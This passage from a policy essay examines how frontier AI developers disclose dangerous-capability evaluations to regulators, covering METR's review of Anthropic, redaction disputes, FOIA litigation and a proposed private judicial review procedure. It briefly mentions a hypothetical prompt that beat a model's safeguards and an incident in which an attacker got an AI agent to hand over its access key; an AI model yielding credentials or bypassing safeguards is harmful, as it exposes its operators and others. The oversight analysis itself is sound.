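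The institute can still test a model after launch, as any customer can, but it loses the chance to find a flaw while the developer can still fix it quietly. Nobody in Britain could check the reason for the refusal either, because a British court could not review a White House request to two American companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic was much more open with METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its sabotage report. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor could leave less time to test the successor and prepare safeguards.

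The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. In October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

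METR's terms had also improved. An older agreement governed a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious. For the study of AI research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

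METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

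When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

The benchmarks alone are weak evidence for "twice", because a range that begins at 1.1 includes almost no acceleration. METR also relied on interviews and internal records. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An experiment set up in an afternoon may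 still have to wait for a training run, and it may still fail.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was subjective and uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

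METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

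### What METR could not publish

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers couldn't see most of the evidence for that figure.

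METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table is a little like a Vaughn index, which the agency that wants secrecy writes in a freedom of information case, but METR wrote this one as an outsider that had read the evidence and could say how much each gap mattered. METR said that the table and the notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

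The right to say whether a finding depends on redacted material is valuable because readers might otherwise assume that the visible evidence was enough. But this right does not let readers check the finding. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

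Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's responsible scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR had seen the redacted passages and could have judged whether the company's reason for redacting them was true. It had assessed each of Anthropic's redactions in its sabotage review earlier in the year, but this time, according to Brinsa, it reported the company's reason without endorsing it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. That is a serious weakness in the arrangement, because the only outsider who has read the evidence, unlike a judge, needs the company's permission to see more.

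### The public and private risk reports

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. Anthropic had published one version of the report and given METR a private one, so METR could compare them.

The differences were small but informative. Brinsa reported that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

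The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A reader of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

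To find this problem, someone had to compare the public report with the files behind it, as with the Carter Page surveillance applications. An outsider could not have found it from the report alone. A judge who reads only the passages a company has redacted might also miss this kind of omission, because the public and private wording may be in different documents.

### The committee's two requests

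On November 27 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had called for AI legislation nine days earlier, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted METR report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to provide either the full report or the omitted material. She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

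Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from giving it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

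Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. White had explained how rivals might benefit from the information, but members of Parliament do not train frontier models. To refuse it, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak or publish the material, or that its members do not need it.

White's letter could also support a safety argument, although she did not make one. She noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and wanted a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason beyond profit to keep research methods from competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much this reason influenced the redactions, because the commercial motive would lead to the same ones. The safety argument is about the information reaching another developer, so it gives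 little reason to refuse a reader who can keep a secret.

### What a Commons committee can do

Commons select committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records". They usually start with a request, as Byrne has done, and can then issue a formal order. A committee cannot punish disobedience itself and has to report it to the House of Commons, which can find the person in contempt. The House last fined anyone in 1666 and has not imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century. In 2019 it admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to appear before a committee, and a few months later he was working as the prime minister's chief adviser.

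A committee also cannot enforce an order against someone abroad, and Anthropic and METR are both in California. If White has the unredacted report in Britain, the committee could order her to produce it, but she may never have had a copy.

In 2018 another Commons committee did obtain an American company's confidential documents. It was investigating Facebook when it learned that Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London and had access to internal Facebook documents from the lawsuit. The committee ordered him to hand them over. Officials brought him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned, and he complied. The committee published about 250 pages of the documents that December, although a California court had sealed them.

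The episode gives Anthropic a reasonable ground for caution. A committee can promise to read something in confidence, but no court can enforce that promise, because the law protects what Parliament publishes. Violating a judge's protective order, by contrast, can bring penalties. The company could still reduce the risk by letting a few members read the redacted passages at its office without keeping a copy, much as the lawyers in the Diablo Canyon case read the plant's security plan. The members would probably need an expert's help, since most MPs would struggle to interpret a table of algorithmic progress.

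### A dangerous finding that officials did receive

The day after White's refusal, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more dangerous findings. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods from the public.

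This is a straightforward public-safety claim, since an attacker could use the methods against systems still in use. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

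Specialists outside the two companies have therefore been able to assess the claim, though the public still does not know the details. In this case the danger was a reason to tell officials, who can replace vulnerable cryptography before someone else finds the same weakness. Anthropic refused the Commons committee for a commercial reason, and the information it withheld would be of little use to a terrorist.

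But the companies may have found this disclosure unusually easy, because the weaknesses are in cryptography that other people designed and finding them is an impressive achievement. A biology result showing that one of their own models was unsafe could delay that model's release or lead to a fine. The cryptography case shows that a developer can give a government a dangerous finding without publishing it, but it is weaker evidence that developers will do so when the finding could harm them.

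### The White House's own secrets

The US government has also withheld information about AI testing. The White House said it had completed a voluntary framework on August 1 for reviewing advanced models before release, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House science office, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly asked the companies to keep their models from the British.

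Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued that the executive was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without legislation or outside oversight. This may overstate what the framework does if participation really is voluntary. The government will not release the framework's text, which would help settle the point.

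In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record: the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" that could use a model before release, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies joined a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

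The government answered on October 30 with a letter and a Vaughn index. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, saying it could not separate out anything for release.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a statute on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
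| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity statute; confidential commercial information |

The government's ground for withholding internal deliberation and legal advice also covers communications with the president. It makes the most sense for the draft order, which discussed the authority of different offices. It seems less suited to the framework, because the White House had described the framework as finished and companies presumably had to read it before joining. The government's other grounds may still be valid. For instance, a detailed account of how officials test a model for hacking ability could help someone evade the test.

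The messages to AI companies contained the names of trusted partners, which the government said it had derived from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted for national security purposes. It was therefore protecting the companies' commercial secrets as well as the government's own secrets. If some partners have announced their early access, releasing their names would do the companies little commercial harm, but the government could reply that official confirmation still matters, as it did in *Zubaydah*.

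A judge could test much of this by reading the records. Sixty pages would take an afternoon to read, whereas the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit over the Iran hostage rescue involved 14,000. The judge could see whether the framework is a final policy, and whether the messages contain anything beyond a list of names, without understanding how a frontier model works. On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed. Its account does not mention any request for the judge to inspect the records privately.

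### The case that has not arisen

No frontier developer in these disputes cited public safety to refuse a regulator's binding demand for dangerous-capability results. The British institute and METR had no power to compel anyone, and the Commons committee, which is not a regulator, has so far only asked. In the United States, the government was the party resisting disclosure.

The European Commission is the regulator most able to bring about such a case. It could use its new powers to request the evidence missing from METR's assessment if it thought it needed that evidence to judge whether Anthropic was properly managing the risks of automated research. Anthropic's commercial objection would be weaker than it was with the committee, because the Commission has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. The company would also risk a large fine if it refused the request and lost.

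## The case for and against letting a judge decide in private

Suppose a regulator demands a developer's dangerous-capability results and the developer refuses, saying they are too dangerous to send. Judges have long experience with such claims, but mostly from disputes with governments. A company is in some ways easier to overrule than a president, but a regulator seeking test results is in a very different position from a defendant on trial, as Burr was.

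### How far *Burr* helps

Marshall gave weight to Jefferson's judgment largely because Jefferson was president. A judge who overrules a president overrules the head of another branch of government, and courts have been wary of that ever since. A frontier developer is a company with no such standing, and a legislature can make it hand over documents just as Congress makes chemical plants hand over their accident analyses. If a court could subpoena Jefferson's papers and consider his reasons for secrecy afterwards, it can do the same to a developer with much less hesitation.

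A developer might reply that Marshall was deferring to Jefferson's knowledge as well as his rank. Garry Wills reads Jefferson's certificate as expert evidence, and a developer's biologists are experts on their own model. Their expertise is a good reason for a court to hear them but a poor reason to let them decide, because a court can question an expert, hear a rival one and disbelieve both.

The comparison is weaker for the party seeking the document. Burr faced a possible death sentence and wanted evidence to use in open court. He had a constitutional right to obtain it, and Marshall was responsible for the fairness of his trial. A regulator wants to read a document in confidence to carry out a statutory duty, not to prepare for a trial. The best argument for disclosure in 1807 therefore doesn't apply, but neither does the best argument for secrecy, since nobody is proposing to disclose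 virology protocols in open court.

The analogy may also be unnecessary. An American regulator with subpoena powers generally has to show only that a document is relevant to a lawful inquiry, and companies have no general privilege for dangerous information. A new law that let judges approve refusals would give developers a defence they now lack. In the European Union, it would weaken the Commission's access, since the Commission can normally read the finding. Private review would be more useful in California and New York, where officials have no express right to the unredacted documents and a dispute over them could drag on without any clear procedure.

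*Burr* is more useful for its methods. Marshall wanted the president's own reasons for withholding evidence, treated the defendant, the public and the jury as separate audiences, and attached a consequence to secrecy. On Akhil Amar's reading, the government would have to give up the prosecution. An AI company usually has a model to sell, and a legislature could make it choose between withholding a dangerous-capability finding and releasing the model.

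### Who has proposed something similar

The closest published proposal is in Hattingh's *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), which examined the state bills while they were still drafts. Under the proposal, developers would send their proposed redactions to the attorney general with a justification. The attorney general could challenge a redaction after giving the company a hearing and a chance to suggest another way of disclosing the information. An independent administrative body could review the redactions instead. Hattingh also proposed barring companies from claiming trade secrecy for information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

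His proposal is about trade secrets in published documents. A company that failed to justify a redaction as a trade secret could still redact the same passage on public-safety grounds. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, also warn that such exceptions to trade-secret law are likely to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied how courts handle requests for evidence about automated systems in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They describe a "Catch-22" in which a litigant cannot show why the evidence matters without first seeing some of it. They propose a test for deciding when private control of evidence has gone too far, and suggest that courts can often substitute one form of access for another. For example, a company might keep its source code private but let the other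 side run the system.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would avoid much of the argument. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes licensed verification organisations that could read the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The developer could then seek a quick hearing and go to court, but the court would be reviewing the suspension, after the verifier had already read the evidence.

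The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would also let a new Commerce Department official set standards for how companies justify redactions. It would block new state obligations on the same subjects, and its sponsors name California's and New York's laws as targets.

### A model procedure

The following procedure is new. No statute contains it, and neither Hattingh nor the bill's sponsors have endorsed it. It assumes that a regulator can legally demand evaluation results and must keep them confidential.

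1. The regulator names the model and the evaluation, cites its legal power and explains what it is trying to find out. If it does not know which tests exist, it first demands a list.
2. Within five working days, the developer hands over everything it does not dispute. For the rest, a senior officer signs a claim saying that he or she has read the material and believes that giving it to this regulator would endanger people. Knowingly signing a false claim is an offence.
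3. The developer supplies an index of the disputed passages. For each one, it explains what kind of information the passage contains, how an attacker could use it, whether it is already public, and why the regulator's security is inadequate.
4. A judge reads the passages in private with a security-cleared technical expert whom the court has chosen and who has no financial interest in any developer. A specialist from the regulator reads them too, but may not tell colleagues what they contain until the judge rules. Both sides argue in a closed hearing, and the developer has to prove its claim.
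5. For each passage, the judge orders full access, on-site inspection without copying, a substitution, or withholding. The judge publishes the reasons, leaving out only the dangerous details.
6. A developer that disobeys pays a daily fine and cannot release the model. The regulator may also assume that the missing passage is as damaging as it reasonably could be.
7. Either side can appeal within a week, and the appeal court has two weeks to rule. The disputed passages stay with the developer in the meantime.

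Most of these parts have been in use elsewhere for decades. Marshall and the justices in *Reynolds* both insisted that a responsible official make the claim personally. The index is a Vaughn index, from freedom of information cases, with the more detailed explanations of danger that the Diablo Canyon appeal board demanded. A member of that board suggested the private reading by specialists. The substitutions come from the law on secrets in criminal trials. The assumption in step 6 is a version of the one Marshall allowed Burr's lawyers to make about the passages Jefferson had removed.

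The index has to be much fuller than companies would probably like. In a proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic suggested that companies "briefly" identify and justify their redactions. That may be enough for the public, but a judge needs to know how the danger would come about. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that companies can claim trade secrecy for information that does not qualify, and that nobody can tell without some disclosure.

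### One invented evaluation, part by part

Everything in this example is invented. A developer releases a model and says it gives no significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make a biological weapon. The published system card redacts one study on public-safety grounds. In that study, 40 science graduates wrote plans for producing a known virus, and half of them could use the model. Experts marked the plans out of 100, and the graduates with the model averaged 62, while the others averaged 35. The testers also found a prompt that made the public version of the model answer questions it should have refused.

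The regulator asks for the whole study to check whether the developer's threshold judgment was reasonable. The developer refuses to hand over any of it.

The scores are an easy decision for the judge, who orders full access to them. The numbers 62 and 35 contain no biological information, and the developer cannot explain how an attacker would use them. They are embarrassing because the model made a large difference.

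In a twelve-page memorandum, the developer concluded that the model fell short of the threshold because nearly every plan failed at the same step. Two pages name the step and describe how the best plans almost got past it, which would tell an attacker where to concentrate. A substitution might say only that "participants failed at a necessary step", but then the regulator could not check whether that step is a real obstacle or one that a determined person would solve in a month. The judge orders full access to ten pages and on-site inspection of the other two.

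The test tasks are 30 assignments with a grading key. The court's expert finds the contents of 22 in textbooks and published papers, so the regulator gets copies of those. The other eight include troubleshooting advice that the developer's specialists wrote and never published. Two virologists from the regulator read these eight at the developer's office. They can report whether the assignments were realistic and the marking fair, but they cannot take copies.

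The elicitation file shows that the testers used a helpful-only version, gave each participant ten hours and capped the model's output. The regulator needs these facts because a tight limit could make a dangerous model look safe, and they are useless to an attacker. The file also contains the prompt that beat the safeguards. The regulator needs to know how often the prompt works and whether the developer has blocked it, but not the exact words. The judge therefore lets the developer withhold the text and orders a signed statement that the prompt succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The court's expert tries the prompt again after the developer has fixed the problem.

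The developer ultimately withholds one prompt from a file it had described as too dangerous to send. The regulator would fare worse if the fix failed or the file contained a complete working protocol. But the judge needed specialist help with only a few of these decisions. Several depended on whether the information was already public or whether the regulator could do its job without it.

### Weighing a leak against oversight

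The hard passages need some way of comparing the danger of sharing them with the danger of leaving the regulator ignorant. A simple test, also a new construction, is that a judge should allow withholding only if

chance of a leak × harm from the leak > chance that the regulator acts × harm averted.

Each term covers only the difference that disclosure makes. The chance of a leak is the extra chance that comes from giving the passage to the regulator, since hackers might steal it from the developer anyway. The regulator's action counts only if the regulator would not have acted without the passage and the developer would not have fixed the problem on its own. The judge also has to subtract the harm the regulator might do by misunderstanding the finding and blocking a safe and useful model.

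The judge should apply the test to each form of access, because a document is much less likely to leak if the regulator reads it at the developer's office than if the developer sends a copy. In the table, every figure is invented and harm is in arbitrary units. In the starting case, a copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking and an on-site reading has a 0.1 per cent chance. A leak would cause 100 units of harm. The regulator has a 5 per cent chance of averting 60 units of harm if it gets a copy, and a 4 per cent chance if it can only read on site.

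| Invented case | Copy: leak harm | Copy: harm averted | On site: leak harm | On site: harm averted | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | On-site inspection |
| Regulator has excellent security (0.2% chance of a copy leaking) | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | Full access |
| Regulator rarely acts (0.5% with a copy, 0.4% on site) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | On-site inspection |
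| Developer has mostly fixed the problem (2 units left to avert) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Withholding |
| Passage is mostly public already (5 units of leak harm) | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 2.4 | Full access |

A judge choosing between a copy and nothing would order the copy in the starting case, because its benefit of 3.0 units exceeds its leak harm of 1.0. On-site inspection is better still, because it reduces the benefit by 0.6 units but the leak harm by 0.9. A copy becomes the best choice only if its chance of leaking falls below 0.7 per cent. Above 3 per cent, a copy is worse than giving the regulator nothing.

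The answers depend entirely on the inputs, and nobody can estimate most of them well. Lowering the regulator's chance of acting from 5 per cent to half a per cent reverses the verdict on a copy, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree by that much. The test is more useful for identifying which disagreement matters. If the parties differ mainly about leaks, the judge needs evidence about computer security. If they differ about whether the regulator would act, its past conduct is relevant, and neither question requires much biology.

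The test also makes the judge consider how likely a catastrophe is, which Judge Warren did less carefully than he should have in the hydrogen bomb case. With a frontier model, both disclosing the findings and withholding them may risk a catastrophe. A leaked protocol might help someone start an epidemic, but so might a dangerous model that the regulator failed to stop. Making the epidemic ten times worse multiplies the expected harm on both sides by ten, so it doesn't change the answer.

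The test leaves out the rule's effect on later cases. A developer that knows officials will read its evaluations has a reason to run them honestly, even if the officials never act on what they read. This makes the case for disclosure somewhat stronger than the figures alone would make it.

### Deference, delay and one-sided hearings

The best argument against using judges is their record since 1974. They have upheld the government's national-security claims in about 96 per cent of freedom of information cases, often without reading the documents. A judge who believes an intelligence officer's affidavit about harmless legal fees will probably find a biologist's affidavit about a virus even more persuasive.

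Some of that deference is specific to the executive, and courts should not extend it to a company. But courts have also been too trusting of companies. In *Chubbs*, a California case that Cen and colleagues discuss, a criminal defendant asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The court refused, partly because published studies and expert testimony were available. The program's developer, a prosecution witness, had produced much of that material.

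A New Jersey court considering the same program in *Pickett* reached the opposite result and ordered access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also point to an audit of a similar program's code. The audit had found an undisclosed design choice, which researchers later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. This helped the defence's case, but a court considering the first dispute over a biology evaluation would have no such example. That is why the procedure puts the burden on the developer and gives the judge an independent expert.

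Such experts may be hard to find. Few people know both virology and model evaluation, and many of them work for developers or hope to. Anthropic says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A court could apply the same rule and appoint two experts from different fields, but it might still have to rely on someone who hopes to get a consulting contract.

Delay is a more practical problem. The *Washington Post*'s lawsuit over the Iran rescue mission was still going after seven years, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 in little more than two months. A ruling about a model that nobody uses any more would be mostly of historical interest. The proposed timetable allows roughly three weeks at first instance and three more for an appeal, which is optimistic because lawyers can find reasons to ask for more time. The ban on releasing the model while the developer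 disobeys an order gives the developer, the side most likely to want delay, a reason to avoid it. A legislature could go further and bar release during the dispute itself. Neither measure helps much if the model is already on sale or in use inside the company. In that case, the judge would need the power to order an immediate on-site reading.

One-sided hearings are dangerous because a judge cannot consider facts that nobody has supplied. The Carter Page applications misled four judges by omitting facts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* says that the surveillance court has never completely rejected one of the government's annual certifications for broad categories of intelligence collection. That record offers little reassurance, but it does not prove that judges approve the certifications automatically, since they may have asked for changes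 before approving some of them.

Letting the regulator's specialist read the disputed passages removes most of the one-sidedness, but the file could still be misleading, so someone also has to compare the evaluation report with the raw records behind it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists unredacted reports, evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs among the documents that let an outsider check a developer's claims. It also warns that preparing them takes time, because lawyers have to look for personal data and irrelevant material. The judge's expert could instead ask for a random sample of transcripts. An employee who knows what the developer left out may be more valuable than either, which is a reason for New York to restore the whistleblower protections it dropped.

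### Every extra reader

Hackers have already attacked organisations that hold this kind of information. The most relevant example is the intrusion at the US chemical-security agency, followed by METR, which receives confidential material from several developers. METR (2026) described two incidents that it considered near misses.

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive information was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application, which AI had largely written, silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's models, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange errors, and because the developer had given it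 the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

In May attackers began using AI agents to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses, and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. METR had received a tip that the attackers seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database. A bug in the tool could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data, and the database mistakenly included some sensitive output from models. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data.

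METR keeps its most sensitive material behind separate barriers, which limited the damage in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May the barrier failed because someone had put sensitive data outside it. METR's finding that nobody took the data is plausible, since an attacker would have had to exploit the bug and then find the sensitive records without triggering any error messages. But METR was reporting on its own security, and it showed a draft to several AI companies, whose comments led to minor changes in wording.

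These incidents are a strong argument against sending copies to a court, a regulator and an appeal court, each with its own computers, but a much weaker one against letting four or five people read a document in a locked room. Schulhofer found no recorded leak from judges reading classified documents, although few hackers may have tried. Developers also share sensitive material voluntarily. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, Accenture and METR, and was in early talks with other organisations in October. A company that has given several outside evaluators access would struggle to argue that adding one judge makes the risk intolerable.

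*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works properly only if it protects the evaluator's secrets as well as those of the model's owner. A judge might therefore have to keep a regulator's private test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to do well on them.

### Less testing, compelled speech and the government's interest

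A developer that must hand over bad results has a reason to produce fewer of them. It could skip an alarming test or leave a discouraging result unrecorded. A judge's private review can't prevent this, because the judge can inspect only the records that exist. Legislatures have to require the tests and set a minimum standard for them, as the EU's Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. Government testers can also run some evaluations themselves. Any disclosure law risks reducing testing, but keeping results confidential probably lowers that risk, since much of what a company fears is bad publicity.

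American companies might also argue that disclosure laws compel them to speak. xAI made this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that courts generally review requirements to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information" fairly leniently. A test score should qualify, though a company's opinion that its model is close to enabling a catastrophe is more debatable. The objection is weaker here than in xAI's case, because a confidential demand for existing records doesn't require a company to say anything to the public.

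The companies' property argument is more serious. Hattingh describes *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in which the US Supreme Court held that breaking the EPA's promise to keep pesticide data secret would raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy. In 2002 an appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even without an explicit promise, because companies had traditionally been able to keep them secret. Confidential access leaves most of a secret's commercial value intact. Still, Hattingh sensibly advises writing the exceptions into law early, before developers can say they invested billions expecting complete secrecy.

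The objection that ought to worry developers most is that the government may want to use what they disclose. An elicitation method that makes a model good at breaking into computers is valuable to an intelligence agency. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* reported in August that a group led by the National Security Agency was developing the White House framework, under which companies give the government up to thirty days' access to a model before release. No rule required the group to publish how it assessed the models. An official who reads a file for safety reasons could pass it to a colleague who wants to use it.

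One response is to keep the safety regulator apart from the spies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, quotes Trahan as saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A judge can reinforce this separation by ordering officials to use a passage only for the stated inquiry, and by letting them inspect it without making copies. Such an order would be hard to police, and the government might claim the state secrets privilege if anyone tried to find out whether it had obeyed. But without a judge, the developer would have nobody to ask for a limit. This is the best reason to involve a court, even if one thinks developers should rarely be able to withhold anything.

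### Other people who could decide

The simplest alternative is to require developers to give the regulator everything. This is fast, and the regulator does not have to argue about documents it has not seen. The EU comes close to this for companies that sign its Code, and the American bill would move in the same direction. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, developers would have to give unredacted copies of certain reports to the Commerce Department official, and the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the verifiers' assessments.

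Unrestricted access works well if the regulator is competent, secure and honest about why it wants the material. If it is none of these, the developer has no remedy before the damage is done. An understaffed regulator may also collect files it never reads, which raises the chance of a leak without preventing any harm. One critique of the American bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. On balance, unrestricted access is still the better default, because the regulator is entitled to most of the material and would otherwise waste months proving it. The judge should then decide how officials read the few passages that would be dangerous to copy, not whether the regulator may know the finding. Occasionally, the judge should also protect something the regulator does not need.

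A specialist tribunal could do that job too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's boards had technically trained members, who could see for themselves how a saboteur might use a security plan. Under *Patel*, an administrative law judge can give a company the neutral review it must have before facing a penalty. A tribunal that heard every dispute would learn which claims are usually exaggerated, whereas an ordinary judge might see one case in a career. But no developer has yet refused a regulator's binding demand on public-safety grounds, so the tribunal might have nothing to do for years. It might also become too close to the agency or the industry. A small panel of judges with a standing list of cleared experts would have most of these advantages and could hear other cases between these disputes.

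Independent evaluators already have the expertise to review withheld findings and, increasingly, the access. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies publish a redaction policy and that named outsiders without conflicts of interest review each redaction. METR has partly done this by saying when its findings depend on material that readers cannot see. An evaluator can start work within days, continue for months, and notice when a report omits something important.

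Its weakness is that it needs the developer's consent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator inside one company from working at a rival at the same time. A third person told Reuters that information a company regards as intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risk.

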